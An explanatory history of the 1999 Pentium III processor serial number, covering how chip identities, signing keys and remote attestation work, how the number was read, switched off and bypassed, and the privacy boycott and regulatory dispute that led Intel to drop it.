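# The Pentium III serial number, trusted computing and the dispute over chip identities

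## Serial numbers, cryptographic keys and what they reveal about a computer

A chip identity is a value that distinguishes one processor from every other processor of the same model. Manufacturers may create one to handle warranty claims, trace stolen goods, help a company keep track of its machines, or let a distant server recognise a computer that connects to it. The last use caused a public controversy. In January 1999 Intel, which made most of the processors in personal computers, announced that every Pentium III would carry a processor serial number (PSN) that software could read. Intel presented the number as a way to make online shopping safer. Privacy groups saw it as a way to track people online and called for a boycott.

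Similar arguments followed over a security component in later PCs, a Microsoft plan for Windows and, in the 2020s, AI chips (the processors that train and run large AI models). People on every side have used "serial number" and "identity" for things with very different properties.

### Three kinds of chip identity

The oldest kind of chip identifier is a number printed on the chip's package. To read it, someone has to open the machine and usually remove the cooling hardware. Programs can't read the number, so websites can't either. The ink is also easy to remove, and a dishonest dealer can print something else in its place.

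A program can read a serial number stored in a chip by running an instruction, and can then send the number anywhere. The PSN, a 96-bit value, was of this kind. In *Re: Intel announcements at RSA '99*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, Kuhn (1999) pointed out that many PCs already held serial numbers in their start-up firmware and attached devices, and that a simple routine could combine these into one identifier for the whole machine.

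A signing key works differently, because the secret part never leaves the chip. That part is one of a pair of mathematically related numbers. NIST's *Glossary*, which the US standards agency publishes with its guidelines on digital identity, defines the private key as the half that its holder does not make public and the public key as the half that anyone may know. The chip uses the private key to sign a message, and anyone with the public key can then check that the matching private key produced the signature for that message. Working out the private key from the public one is impossible in practice.

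Kuhn thought Intel had gone only halfway. He argued that a processor with real security value would hold a key pair in a tamper-resistant part of the chip, where even the operating system could not freely access it. Most designs after the Pentium III took roughly this approach.

### Why a number can be copied and a signature cannot

Suppose Alice's PC has a readable serial number, and an online bookshop and a bank both accept it as a sign that they are dealing with her machine. *Intel Flap Raises Challenges Concerning Privacy and Authentication* (Oram, 1999) describes what a dishonest administrator at the shop could do. The administrator copies Alice's number from the shop's records, connects to another business and uses a program to send the number. If that business is the bank, it receives the correct number and cannot tell whether it came from a Pentium III or a text file.

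The cryptographer Schneier (1999), in *Intel's Processor ID*, compared the scheme to a national identity card that shopkeepers may not inspect, so they can only ask for the number and accept whatever the customer replies. Programs on Alice's PC have the same problem, since someone can patch the operating system to intercept the request and return a false number, even if the chip has no flaw.

If Alice's chip has a signing key, the bank can challenge it each time she connects by sending a random number it has never used before, called a nonce. The chip signs the nonce, and the bank checks the signature with her public key. Even if the administrator recorded all of Alice's visit to the bookshop, the recorded signature is for the bookshop's challenge. The bank's challenge is different, and only the private key can produce a valid signature for it. If the challenges are random 128-bit numbers,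 the chance that the bank's matches the recorded one is 1 in 2^128, or about 1 in 3.4 × 10^38.

The fresh challenge matters as much as the signature because, as NIST notes, a digital signature alone gives no protection against replay. If the chip signed the sentence "this is Alice's computer" once and reused the result, the administrator could copy the signed sentence as easily as a serial number. A fresh challenge does not prevent live relaying, in which the administrator passes the bank's challenge to Alice's chip while she is online with the shop and forwards the reply. Careful protocols therefore have the chip sign the name of the intended recipient along with the challenge.

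Schneier still considered one use of a readable serial number sound, though Intel had ruled it out. This was a public database of stolen processors, like the registers of vehicle identification numbers. A buyer with the chip in hand would read its number and look it up. This works because the buyer, who wants the true number, also controls the software that reads it, whereas over the internet someone else controls that software.

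### Certificates and remote attestation

A valid signature shows that the signer holds a particular private key, but the bank still has to find out whether that key is in a real chip or in software. It can do this with a certificate, a digital document in which a trusted body, the certificate authority, binds a public key to an identifier and signs the result. A chip's manufacturer can act as the certificate authority by signing, at the factory, a statement that a given public key belongs to a genuine chip. The bank then needs only the manufacturer's public key in advance to check millions of chips.

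Trust in the key therefore depends a good deal on the factory. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an internet engineering document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues that sets out a common vocabulary for the field, describes two ways of installing the key. The manufacturer can generate it elsewhere and copy it onto the device, so the secret has existed outside the chip and the factory has had to guard it. Alternatively, the device can generate its own key, and the factory handles only the public half. A buyer who distrusts the manufacturer or its government has good reason to ask which method the manufacturer used.

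With a certified key in place, a device can report more than its name. Remote attestation is a signed statement from a device about its identity or its software, which someone elsewhere checks. Birkholz and colleagues give an example that runs in stages:

1. When the machine starts, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the small program that loads the operating system. Measuring usually means computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the program changes. The result goes where the bootloader cannot alter it.
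2. The bootloader measures the core of the operating system before starting it.
3. The device signs these measurements, along with a fresh nonce if the checker has sent one.
4. A verifier compares the measurements with known good values and passes its finding to the relying party, the organisation that has a decision to make. A bank, for instance, might refuse to transact with a machine whose state it does not know.

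In these designs, which engineers call trusted computing, hardware measures the software, protects the keys and can report the measurements to others. The word "trusted" has caused much confusion, because a valid attestation shows which software the machine loaded but not whether that software is free of faults or serves the owner's interests.

Birkholz and colleagues write that in many cases attestation also requires that a device's user or owner be unable to extract or modify the key, since anyone who could would be able to forge the reports. In one of their examples, a manufacturer installs a machine-learning model on the devices it sells and wants to keep attackers, potentially including the customer, from seeing the details. The device receives the key that decrypts the model only after it passes attestation. The customer who bought the device is therefore treated as a possible attacker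 on it. Much of the later dispute over trusted computing concerned this arrangement.

### Linkability

Signatures address forgery but don't stop the tracking that privacy groups objected to in 1999. That tracking depends on linkability, the ability to tell that two records or messages came from the same device.

A person might post from one home PC under two pseudonyms, as "Heron" in a forum about a medical condition and as "Kestrel" in a forum for critics of the government. If 1,000 people use both forums, an observer who has only both sets of logs should put the chance that Heron wrote a given Kestrel post at about 1 in 1,000. Pfitzmann and Hansen's *Anon Terminology v0.33*, a widely used set of definitions, treats two messages as unlinkable when the observer's probability that one person sent both stays sufficiently close to 1 divided by the number of possible senders. If both forums record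 the processor's serial number and the numbers match, that probability rises to near certainty, with some doubt remaining because people may share a computer.

Neither forum has the user's real name yet. But if Kestrel buys a book by credit card from a shop that also logs the serial number, that number links the buyer's name to both pseudonyms. Cooper (2013), in *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols*, describes the same step with ordinary web logs, where a site that does not know who its users are can identify them by matching its records against those of a site that does. Gladman (1999), in *Report on the Intel Pentium III Processor Serial Number Feature*, written for a British civil liberties group, raised the case of two pseudonyms on one PC and pointed to countries where people use false names to speak about politics without fear of persecution.

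Kuhn was unconvinced by such worries, arguing that serial numbers identify processors, not people, and that people use many processors and replace them every few years. The first point fairly corrects much of the press coverage, such as CNNfn's *Pentium III battle persists* (1999), which described the PSN as something that would verify the identities of individual users. It is weaker as a defence of the number, because linking Heron to Kestrel requires only that the same person used one machine for both. The few years before a processor is replaced are also a long time over which to log its use.

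Internet users in 1999 already left traces. The best known was the cookie, a small file that a website places on a visitor's computer and that the browser returns on later visits. In *Public Workshop on Online Profiling*, testimony to the US Federal Trade Commission, Mulligan (1999) followed a single search on the AltaVista search engine and then listed the cookies on the test computer. They contained four different identifiers, set by AltaVista, the advertising network DoubleClick and two other addresses. The browser returned each one only to the domain that had set it, and the user could refuse or delete it. Cookies were not harmless, since DoubleClick placed advertisements on about 1,500 sites and could follow one cookie across all of them. But a bookshop could not have used AltaVista's identifier to recognise the computer.

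Every site a computer contacts can see its IP address, the number that directs internet traffic to that computer. Weinberg (2000), in *Hardware-Based ID, Rights Management, and Trusted Systems*, explained that most home users at the time received a different address each time they logged on. Police could trace these users through the internet provider's records, but a shop or advertiser with only the addresses generally could not. Customers with always-on broadband had less protection because they tended to keep one address for longer.

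For Weinberg, the PSN stood out because it was a common identifier, meaning that unrelated companies would all see the same value. Customer databases are usually hard to merge because each company labels its customers in its own way, and a shared label removes that difficulty. This is also the best reply to Kuhn's point about the serial numbers that PCs already had. Two companies could have built matching identifiers from those numbers, but they would first have had to agree on how to combine them, and a new network card could have changed the result. Intel's number required no such agreement, and the owner could change it only by replacing the processor.

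A signing key allows tracking just as a serial number does if the chip shows the same public key to everyone. Cooper lists certificates beside device numbers among the lasting identifiers that allow observers to connect a person's activities, and recommends replacing identifiers from time to time. A permanent key is worse than a serial number in one respect, because a person whose serial number appears in an embarrassing log can say that somebody faked it, which is harder to claim about a signature. The designers of the endorsement key in later PCs wanted unforgeable identities without tracking, so they needed a chip that could prove it was genuine without revealing which chip it was. Birkholz and colleagues describe one such method, direct anonymous attestation, as a way to verify that a device is one of a large set.

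### Five questions to ask of any chip identity

The properties above vary independently, so it helps to put the same questions to each system.

1. Who can read the identity? It may be a technician with the case open, any program on the machine, or any server that the machine contacts.
2. Can someone forge it? For a readable number the answer depends on who controls the software that reads it. For a key it depends on how well the chip and the factory protect the secret.
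3. Does every reader see the same value? If so, separate records become linkable.
4. Who can switch it off, and at what cost? Weinberg warned that websites and software companies could refuse to serve anyone whose serial number was off, and expected that most people would then turn it on and leave it on.
5. Who decided that it should exist? Gladman held that much of the 1999 debate over benefits and risks missed this point. The group did not object to a serial number in principle. It objected that Intel had made the choice for PC owners without adequate consultation.

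Good answers to some of these questions rule out good answers to others. An off switch, for example, protects the owner but makes the identity nearly useless to anyone who wants to check up on the owner.

### From home PCs to AI chips

Intel announced the serial number on 20 January 1999 as a first step towards what one of its vice-presidents called "a billion trusted computers". Within months, Weinberg recounts, the company had stopped mentioning it and turned to the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance, which it formed with Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM and Microsoft. Reports in April 2000 said Intel would leave the number out of its next processor. The alliance's work led to the Trusted Platform Module, a component with its own key, and Microsoft's Palladium plan became public in 2002. By 2026 the dispute had extended to AI chips, where the checks concern each chip's identity and location.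 The typical owner is now a company with thousands of processors, and the worry is no longer that someone could link two pseudonyms used on a home PC. But American firms again sell the chips worldwide, and the identity again serves someone other than the owner. Linked records can still expose private information, such as how many chips a company runs, in which country and for which customers.

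## How the Pentium III serial number worked and how it could be read

Intel programmed a serial number into each Pentium III during manufacture, except in the last versions of the chip. The owner could not change the number, and any program on the computer could read it with a few lines of code. Intel published the code in March 1999, soon after the chip went on sale, in an application note for programmers called *Intel Processor Serial Number* (Intel, 1999).

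### Reading the number

The instruction that returns the number, CPUID, is older than the Pentium III. Programs already used it to find out which processor they were running on and which features it had. CPUID returns different information depending on the value that the program has first placed in EAX, one of the processor's registers (small storage slots inside the chip). To read the whole serial number, a program went through these steps:

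1. It put 1 in EAX and ran CPUID. The processor returned 32 bits that describe its type, family, model and revision. These are the first third of the serial number. The same call filled the EDX register with a set of yes-or-no flags, and the flag in bit 18 showed whether the chip had a serial number that was switched on.
2. It put 3 in EAX and ran CPUID again. The processor returned the other 64 bits in two halves, the middle 32 bits of the number in EDX and the last 32 in the ECX register.
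3. It joined the three pieces into one 96-bit value.

Intel's reference entry for the instruction, *CPUID*, gives the same layout for the second call.

Intel asked programmers to display the result as six groups of four hexadecimal digits, each digit standing for four bits. The first eight digits were the same for every chip of one model and revision. Judging by Intel's codes, the number of every early Pentium III began 0000-067, followed by one digit for the revision. Only the remaining 16 digits, which allow 2^64 (about 1.8 × 10^19) values, could distinguish chips of the same model and revision.

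Intel nevertheless warned programmers not to assume that the number was unique. A processor running outside its recommended limits, such as one overclocked by a hobbyist, might misreport its number, and two machines could then report the same one. Intel suggested combining the serial number with another, independent number.

A website cannot run CPUID on a visitor's computer directly, so it needs a program there to do it. In *Law and technology convergence in the data protection field*, Dinant (2001) described how a page could include an ActiveX control or a Java applet, small programs that a browser downloads with the page, to read the number and send it back. In the notes that came with its software for switching the number off, Intel (1999) told users that this would not generally happen without their knowledge, because almost all browsers warned them before downloading executable software.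 But browsers did not ask separately about the serial number, so someone who accepted a control in order to play a game also let it read the number.

### What Intel wanted the number for

Intel presented the number as the first of several security features for the PC. Tom's Hardware's *Latest News from AMD and Intel* reproduced the company's vague list of uses: security applications, "manageability" and "information management". Pat Gelsinger, the vice-president in charge of Intel's desktop products, gave more specific examples in a CNET News interview, which D'jinnie (1999) forwarded to a Linux users' mailing list in *ISPI Clips 8.38*. Thirty websites were about to try the number as a third check after the user name and password. Gelsinger said a criminal who had stolen both would then have to steal the computer as well. Chat rooms could also use the number to block expelled users who returned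 under new names.

Schneier's argument refutes the claim about stealing the computer, because untrusted software can report any number. The criminal needs only a copy of the serial number, and each of the 30 sites would have one. People can use a different password at each site and change any password that leaks, but they could not change the serial number or use a different one at each site.

The third check would still have stopped a thief who had only a password. Gladman accepted that owners might gain some protection if they could tell a bank to authorise payments only from their own PC, but expected no large gain until PCs and their software became much more secure. In February 1999 the security company Rainbow Technologies announced i-Guard, a product developed with Intel that used the serial number to control access to online shops, chat rooms and company networks. Hill (1999), in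 *Rainbow technologies to use P3 serial number*, asked whether someone with six other machines, among them a Macintosh and a Sun, would be locked out of a shop after one visit from a Pentium III. Hill ran a company that sold privacy software, but this practical objection is fair. According to Dinant, no bank had used the number to identify its customers by 2001.

Intel had a partial answer to Schneier's example of the patched operating system. It advised websites to have their downloaded programs run the CPUID instruction themselves instead of asking the operating system for the serial number. This made it harder to report a false number, but a user could still alter the program or the message it sent.

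Schneier's argument applies most strongly to content protection, where a software company or film studio ties its product to a single machine. The customer then has a motive to lie about the number, and also controls the computer. Schneier wrote that he could not design secure copy protection around such a number, and predicted that hackers would release patches to randomise it within days of the chip's launch. That might not have mattered much to a software company that only wanted to stop casual copying by people who would never install such a patch. Oram expected tighter licensing to be the number's main use, and thought it a terrible one, because customers who replaced their computers might have to buy their software again. Gladman accepted that less piracy might lower prices for honest customers, but pointed out that earlier protection schemes had often caused them a good deal of trouble.

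The serial number was better suited to asset management, meaning a company's record of its own machines. The company owns the PCs, controls the software on them and wants the true number, so nobody involved has much reason to lie about it. Intel suggested several related uses, such as setting up PCs remotely and recognising a machine when its user calls the help desk. None of these uses required a website to read the number. Even Hill accepted that it was practical for keeping inventories, though he noted that companies had other ways to do this.

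### Switching the number off

The Pentium III had a control bit that could block software from reading the serial number. According to Intel, this was bit 21 of a control register at hexadecimal address 119. Once software set the bit to 1, the processor stopped returning the serial number, and no program could set the bit back to 0. Only resetting the processor, for example by restarting the computer, made the number readable again. Any program could run CPUID, but only the operating system and its drivers could change the control register.

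With the bit set, the flag in bit 18 changed to 0, as on older chips that had no serial number. But the first CPUID call still returned the processor's model. A program could therefore tell that it was running on a Pentium III with the number switched off, and a website that wanted to turn such visitors away, as Weinberg feared, could easily have identified them.

Software could set the bit but not clear it, so a hostile program could not simply undo the owner's choice while the machine was running. But every reset removed the block, so software had to set the bit again each time the computer started. Intel proposed two ways to do this.

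One was a control utility for Windows. It ran each time Windows started, set the bit if the user wanted the number off, and showed the current state in an icon at the corner of the screen. The other was a setting in the BIOS, the firmware that starts a PC before the operating system loads. Gladman, who worked out the consequences with help from Intel's own staff, found that with the utility alone the number stayed readable for part of every start-up:

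1. When the owner turns on the PC, the processor resets and the number becomes readable. The BIOS leaves it readable unless someone has changed the setting.
2. Windows begins to load and can read the number.
3. Windows runs the components that installed programs have asked it to run at start-up. These can read the number too.
4. The control utility runs and sets the blocking bit.

Any program the owner had installed could use this gap. Installation often required a restart anyway, so the program could read the number without waiting long or doing anything suspicious. The number never changed, so the program had to read it only once. It could then save the number to the hard disk and send it out weeks later, while the utility's icon correctly showed that the number was turned off.

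Gladman drew up a table of the people each switch was likely to deter, which the last two rows below reproduce.

| | Windows utility | BIOS setting |
|---|---|---|
| When it blocks reading | Partway through the start of Windows | Before Windows loads |
| Default that Intel recommended | Number off | Number on |
| Who could use it | Windows users who had installed the utility | Owners whose PC maker had included the setting |
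| Likely to deter | Ethical software suppliers | All software suppliers |
| Unlikely to deter | Unethical software suppliers, malicious hackers, virus writers, police, intelligence agencies | Malicious hackers, virus writers, police, intelligence agencies |

The BIOS setting deterred more people because a supplier could get round it only by tampering with the firmware or its stored settings, which could stop the PC from working. Gladman also thought that reading a number against the owner's wishes was almost certainly a crime in Britain under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, whichever switch the owner had used. That would worry a software company, but criminals would ignore the law, and the police and intelligence agencies would often be exempt from it.

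Intel's recommended defaults gave most people the weaker protection. The company had first planned to leave the number on, but under public pressure it changed the utility's default to off. It still advised PC makers to leave the number on in the BIOS. Intel did not want customers who wanted to use the number to have to adjust the BIOS of a new computer, according to Computerworld's *Chip ID number continues plague Intel*. Some PC makers had agreed to include the BIOS setting and others had not. If a computer came without the utility, the number was on until the buyer installed the utility, according to Intel's notes.

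The utility ran only on Windows. In January, D'jinnie wondered whether Intel would tell Linux users how to turn the number off, and the March application note gave the code. In December, Samuelson (1999) reported in *Re: disabling Intel PSN* that recent development versions of Linux switched the number off at start-up. This protected users better than the Windows utility did, because the kernel set the bit to disable the number before any ordinary program started.

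Shimpi (1999), in *Intel Pentium III*, a review of the chip, complained that buyers could rely only on Intel's utility and Intel's word to confirm that the number was off. A programmer could have written an independent check using the flag in bit 18. Neither the utility nor such a check would have shown whether another program had already read the number.

### The demonstrations of February and March 1999

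By 23 February 1999, days before the Pentium III went on sale, the German computer magazine *c't* had claimed that software could switch the serial number back on. Intel had told customers that switching it back on required a restart. Andreas Stiller, the magazine's processor expert, had found a way to do it using one of the chip's power-saving modes. According to press reports cited by Computerworld, a program sent over the internet could do this without the user's knowledge.

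Tom Waldrop, a spokesman for Intel, accepted that the power-saving mode could cause a reset and that a reset made it possible to turn the number on. He replied that the control utility checked the number every 15 seconds and switched it off again if the user wanted it off. This is a poor defence, because a 500 MHz Pentium III goes through 7.5 billion clock cycles in 15 seconds and a program needs to run CPUID only twice to get the whole number. Intel also said that a representative of the magazine had described the method as proven in theory but not yet demonstrated. Computerworld could not reach the magazine to confirm this, so at the launch it was still unclear whether anyone had made the method work.

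On 10 March Zero-Knowledge Systems (1999), Hill's company in Montreal, announced its own working demonstration. One of its programmers, Mario Contestabile, had written a small ActiveX program that bypassed the control utility and read the serial number while the utility showed it as off. The program then put the number in a cookie to show how easily an attacker could steal it. Zero-Knowledge sold software for private browsing and stood to gain from the publicity, but its evidence was much stronger than the magazine's because any Pentium III owner could try the demonstration on its website.

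George Alfs, another Intel spokesman, had said before the launch that people with malicious intent could hack the utility like any other program. Intel devised the BIOS setting partly in response to criticism of this weakness. But many owners had only the utility, so turning the serial number off did not protect it from software designed to bypass that setting.

### Pentium II chips with an active number

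In the same month, Intel confirmed that some processors already on the market had an unannounced, readable serial number. Oldfield (1999), in *Network*, quoted Alfs as saying that a customer had found the number in mobile Pentium II processors, the laptop version. Intel had included the circuit to test its manufacturing process and meant to switch it off before the chips left the factory, but Alfs said some had "slipped through".

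Accounts differ on how many other chips contained the circuit. An anonymous Intel chip designer told The Register, in *Unique serial number exists in all 25 micron Intel chips*, that nearly every processor made with the company's 0.25-micron process had it, including all Celerons and all current Xeons. Intel replied that some Pentium II and Celeron chips, but by no means all, had contained a prototype, which the factory had disabled. In both accounts, Intel had sold processors containing the circuit without telling the buyers.

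The laptop owners were worse off than people who bought a Pentium III. They had no reason to suspect that their processor had a readable number. Any who heard about it and tried to install version 1.0 of the control utility would have got an error message, because according to Intel's notes it installed only on computers with a Pentium III.

### Could each site have received a different number?

Much of the privacy problem came from every site receiving the same value. A computer could avoid this by sending each site a hash of the serial number and the site's name. If Alice's PC did this, a bookshop and a bank would receive different, seemingly unrelated values. Each site would get the same value every time Alice returned, so it could still recognise her computer, but the two companies would find no matching numbers if they compared customer records.

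This stops simple matching, but it does not stop someone who has a list of serial numbers, because anyone can compute the same hashes. If the list has 100 million entries and a computer can calculate a million hashes a second, hashing every entry with the bookshop's name takes 100 seconds. One of the results will match the value in Alice's record at the bookshop, which reveals her serial number. Doing the same for the bank takes another 100 seconds. The work depends on the number of sites and hardly at all on the number of customers, so after 200 seconds the two companies could match every customer they share whose computer is on the list.

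Without a list, the attacker would have to try all 2^64 possible values, which would take about 585,000 years at the same speed. If Intel had numbered its chips in sequence, an attacker could have produced the list by counting. In the article that D'jinnie forwarded, Gelsinger told CNET that a program generated the numbers at random.

Gelsinger also said that Intel was not keeping the numbers "in any form at all". Intel was more guarded in its notes for the utility, where it said that it generally did not track serial numbers "other than related to the manufacturing process". It promised not to collect numbers linked to identifiable users without their consent. That promise would not have prevented this attack, which needs only a list of serial numbers, without names. A software company whose programs had read the raw number from millions of PCs could also have compiled such a list.

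In the usage guidelines of its application note, Intel advised programmers to treat the number as possibly not unique and to print its letters in capitals. The guidelines do not mention privacy, and the note does not recommend hashing. Microsoft Systems Journal's *Editor's Note* (1999) reported in May that Intel was issuing separate guidelines for websites and software companies on responsible use, but did not describe their contents.

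*Method and apparatus for hardware platform identification with privacy protection* (Mittal and Mi, 2005), a patent that Intel applied for in March 2000, describes a computer that hashes its processor number with a different key for each website and sends only the result. The patent refers to an earlier Intel application on the subject from 26 February 1999, so Intel was working on site-specific numbers at about the time it began selling the Pentium III, which gave every site the same number.

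Mittal and Mi also saw that websites could defeat the scheme by agreeing to use the same key. They proposed basing the key on the site's web address and having a driver, a trusted part of the operating system, compare the key with the address in the browser before the processor computed the hash. Since web addresses are public, the scheme would still fail against someone with a list of serial numbers. But if the raw number never left the processor, ordinary software could not collect such a list, and the manufacturer would be its most likely source.

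The driver protected the user, but companies selling films or software had reason to distrust it, because the user could install rogue software to intercept calls to it. Mittal and Mi therefore proposed another instruction for copy protection, which a program could run without going through the driver. The program would supply a site's key and the expected hash, and the processor would return only "true" or "false". The program could then check that a film was still on the computer used to buy it, without learning a number that anyone could use to track the owner. The owner would have no control over the check, and the patent suggests hiding it in tamper-resistant code so that the user could not tell when it ran.

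## The 1999 campaign against the number and Intel's withdrawal of it

Intel gave up the serial number about 15 months after announcing it. By then privacy groups had organised a boycott, consumer groups had complained to a federal regulator, politicians in Washington and Arizona had objected, and several major PC makers had said they would ship their computers with the number switched off. The boycott got most of the attention, but the PC makers' decision probably did more to make the number useless. Nobody has documented any loss of sales from the boycott.

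### From the announcement to the boycott

Critics were cautious at first. Two days after Intel's announcement of 20 January 1999, *Trials Set for Intel's Embedded Security* (Kanellos and Clark, 1999) reported that few privacy advocates would speak on the record and that many seemed to fear retribution from the company. One who did speak, Deirdre Mulligan of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group in Washington, thought the chip had serious implications for privacy, but that it would be hard to say what they were until the chip went on sale.

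Intel had promised not to keep a register of serial numbers. Pat Gelsinger, the Intel vice-president who defended the number in the same article, acknowledged that this was a voluntary decision and that nothing technical prevented Intel or a PC maker from keeping one, though he thought there were business reasons not to. He also said that Intel's customers had been asking for the feature for years.

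On the same day, Edward Markey, the senior Democrat on the consumer protection subcommittee in the House of Representatives, urged Intel to reconsider and find a better balance between commerce and privacy. The boycott began on Monday 25 January, organised by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) in Washington, Privacy International in London, and Junkbusters, a New Jersey company that lobbied on technology issues. They published a parody of the "Intel Inside" logo that read "Big Brother Inside". Four hours after the boycott began, according to AP's *Intel to change Pentium III due to privacy concerns* (1999), Intel announced that it would turn the number off by default and give away software to keep it off.

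Intel had probably been considering the change already, since four hours is very little time to change the plans for a product about to ship. Tom Waldrop, the Intel spokesman, more or less confirmed this in Clausing's *The Privacy Group That Took On Intel* (1999), saying that the threat of a boycott had "heightened greatly" some concerns that Intel had already heard from others, though less strongly. Clausing reported that companies that did business with Intel had also raised questions. The boycott therefore seems to have settled an argument that had already begun. The Register's *So farewell then, Intel PSN* also mentions vigorous lobbying inside Intel against launching with the number on.

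EPIC had three full-time lawyers, three half-time helpers and an annual budget of $250,000. Intel planned to spend more than 1,200 times that amount, over $300 million, on advertising the Pentium III, according to Computerworld. But EPIC could email more than 10,000 people at almost no cost, and many of them knew a lot about computers. *Privacy Advocacy Groups Versus Intel* (2010), a student's blog post, describes the campaign as almost entirely internet-based. EPIC's lawyers also had experience with such disputes. In 1991, Marc Rotenberg helped stop the software company Lotus from selling a disc of personal information to marketers. He and his colleagues then fought the Clipper Chip, a government plan for encryption hardware to which law enforcement would have had the keys.

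Intel also had a recent reason to worry about complaints that spread online. Brand (1999), in *Intel Chip ID and Privacy*, recalled that in October 1994 a mathematics professor, Thomas Nicely, used the internet to publicise an arithmetic fault in the original Pentium. Andy Grove, who then ran Intel, dismissed the fault as unimportant. IBM stopped buying the chip, and Intel eventually recalled it. In 1999 Intel made its first concession within five days.

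### What Intel had conceded

Intel changed only the default in its Windows control utility, but early reports gave the impression that it would change the chip itself. AP reported that the number would be off by default in processors that Intel had not yet made and distributed.

When Intel previewed the chip on 17 February, it said that many makers of consumer PCs were installing the utility with the number off, and that the utility was not an issue for corporate users. Jason Catlett, the president of Junkbusters, told CNNfn that the January promise had been a "sleight of hand", because the PC makers had controlled the default all along. Howard High, an Intel spokesman, replied that every PC maker would have the utility and that any computer without it would come with a CD. Catlett was right about who controlled the default, and the CD did nothing until the buyer installed the utility from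 it.

The boycott's organisers would have objected even to a switch that worked perfectly. David Banisar of EPIC pointed out that websites could refuse to admit anyone who kept the number off. The organisers wanted Intel to disable the number in every chip it made and recall those it had already shipped. Catlett called the shipped chips "toxic hardware" and wanted them destroyed. Intel executives flew to Washington on Thursday 28 January and met the organisers for two hours, according to Tech Monitor, but did not change their minds. Within minutes of the meeting, EPIC's leaders went to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition regulator, to ask for a recall.

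Critics of EPIC thought it was too quick to attack and too slow to compromise. Rotenberg told Clausing that these issues changed so fast that holding out for the position you wanted was more effective. That may be a good tactic against a company whose product goes on sale in a month, because a recall is much harder to win once millions of people own the chip. Holding out also meant that Intel could end the boycott only by removing the feature.

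Other groups made a similar request more politely. On the day of the Washington meeting, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), CDT and two consumer groups wrote to Craig Barrett, Intel's chief executive. In the letter, which appears in the ACLU's *Privacy Downside to Intel Inside* (1999), they supported Intel's aim of better online security and offered to discuss ways to achieve it. But they wrote that, whether the number was on or off by default, it could turn a largely anonymous Web into one where people had to identify themselves to communicate or shop. They asked Intel to reconsider giving processors unique identifiers at all.

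Cyber-Rights & Cyber-Liberties (UK), the group for which Gladman wrote, took a more moderate position, since it objected to the lack of consultation and not to the number itself. After meeting Intel in early February, Gladman expressed "considerable sympathy" with the boycott but did not join it, and made detailed proposals that would have left the number in the chip:

- PC makers would ship computers with the number switched off in the BIOS and explain its benefits and risks to buyers.
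- Software and internet companies would publicly promise never to read a number that the owner had switched off, and to ask permission even when it was on.
- Any company that sent the number to another computer would first ask the owner and describe every use it would make of it.
- Intel and its competitors would cooperate on security features and consult the public before introducing them.

Gladman thought Intel might not have meant to take the decision away from owners. Chip companies develop products in secret because they fear their competitors, so they cannot consult the public. This explains Intel's mistake better than bad intentions do, and it is why Gladman wanted the manufacturers to stop competing on such features. But Gladman's proposals did not resolve Banisar's objection, because a shop could ask permission to read the number, as Gladman wanted, and still turn away everyone who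 refused.

### Arizona, New York and the FTC

On 27 January Steve May, a Republican in the Arizona House of Representatives, announced that he was preparing a bill to ban the manufacture and sale of processor serial numbers in the state. According to GayToday's *Intel Chip Ban to be Introduced in Arizona*, Intel responded by asking for a meeting. The company had a major factory in Chandler, so the ban could have affected production as well as sales. May did not think Intel's concession went far enough, because he expected Microsoft and other companies to build the number into their software.

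Brand reported that the bill would also stop state agencies from buying computers or processors with serial numbers. This might have affected companies besides Intel, since Sun Microsystems already put serial numbers in its UltraSparc processors, which had drawn few complaints. Reports from the time cover May's plan but no vote on it, and the bill had no visible effect on the chip's launch.

New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, set up an internet bureau and sent the state legislature two privacy bills. *Will Your Computer Tattle on You?* (Williams, 1999) linked these steps to the news about Intel's chip and about a similar number in Windows 98. But one bill dealt with junk email and the other with websites that sold personal information, so neither would have stopped a manufacturer from putting a number in a chip.

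CDT, Consumer Action, Private Citizen and the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse filed the formal complaint with the FTC on 26 February, the day Intel launched the Pentium III. According to WSWS's *Privacy rights threatened by Intel's new computer chip*, they asked the FTC to halt shipments, make PC makers securely switch off the number in any computers they sold, and investigate the chip's effect on privacy.

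The United States had no general privacy law for the groups to use, so they accused Intel of unfair and deceptive trade practices. According to Tech Monitor, they alleged that Intel had deceived consumers by promoting the number as a security feature without mentioning privacy. Unfairness is harder to establish, because the FTC has to show that a practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. On the day of the launch, Intel could have answered that nobody had suffered any harm yet and that owners could switch the number off. The second answer became much weaker on 10 March, when Zero-Knowledge Systems demonstrated a way round the control utility. Banisar responded by calling again for a recall.

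The FTC indicated that it would seriously consider the complaint, and CDT was due to meet the agency on 15 March. Ari Schwartz of CDT told WSWS that a ruling might come as part of the FTC's existing antitrust case against Intel, but none did. In that case, the FTC had accused Intel of using its monopoly power to deny three companies technical information they needed to build computers around its chips. The case ended in August 1999 with a consent order, a binding settlement, according to the FTC's *In the Matter of Intel Corporation, a corporation*. The order restricted Intel's freedom to withhold technical information or processors from customers with whom it had a patent or copyright dispute (FTC 1999). These provisions do not concern serial numbers, and no separate FTC ruling on the privacy complaint has come to light.

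That month, Intel announced that the roughly 200 websites in its "Intel Inside" advertising programme would have to follow an industry group's privacy guidelines by 1 January 2000. The guidelines included telling visitors what information the sites collected. Intel spent $1.3 billion a year on advertising, which gave it some influence over these sites. *Intel Demands Privacy Standards on Ad Sites* (Cox, 1999) described the policy as a move to discourage government regulation, and quoted Banisar as calling the guidelines "virtually worthless". The policy covered websites' use of personal information, and Intel went on selling processors with the serial number.

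### The PC makers switch it off

Around the end of January the boycott's organisers turned to Intel's customers, the PC makers. Brand described a threat to boycott any company that sold a Pentium III computer with the number inside, and The Irish Times' *Intel inside may put privacy offside* reported that the organisers had already called for this wider boycott. PC makers had little reason to take that risk, because they competed for home customers, could all buy the same Intel processors, and earned nothing from the serial number.

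By 26 February IBM, Dell, Gateway, Compaq and some other large manufacturers had said they would disable the number in the BIOS, according to *Computer Makers Join Forces on Privacy Problem* (1999), a summary of a Los Angeles Times report. Buyers could still turn it on. A Gateway vice-president called the BIOS mechanism "completely secure". By Gladman's account that was an exaggeration, but the mechanism was much stronger than the Windows utility. Without an FTC order, it gave many buyers roughly the protection that CDT and its partners requested that same day.

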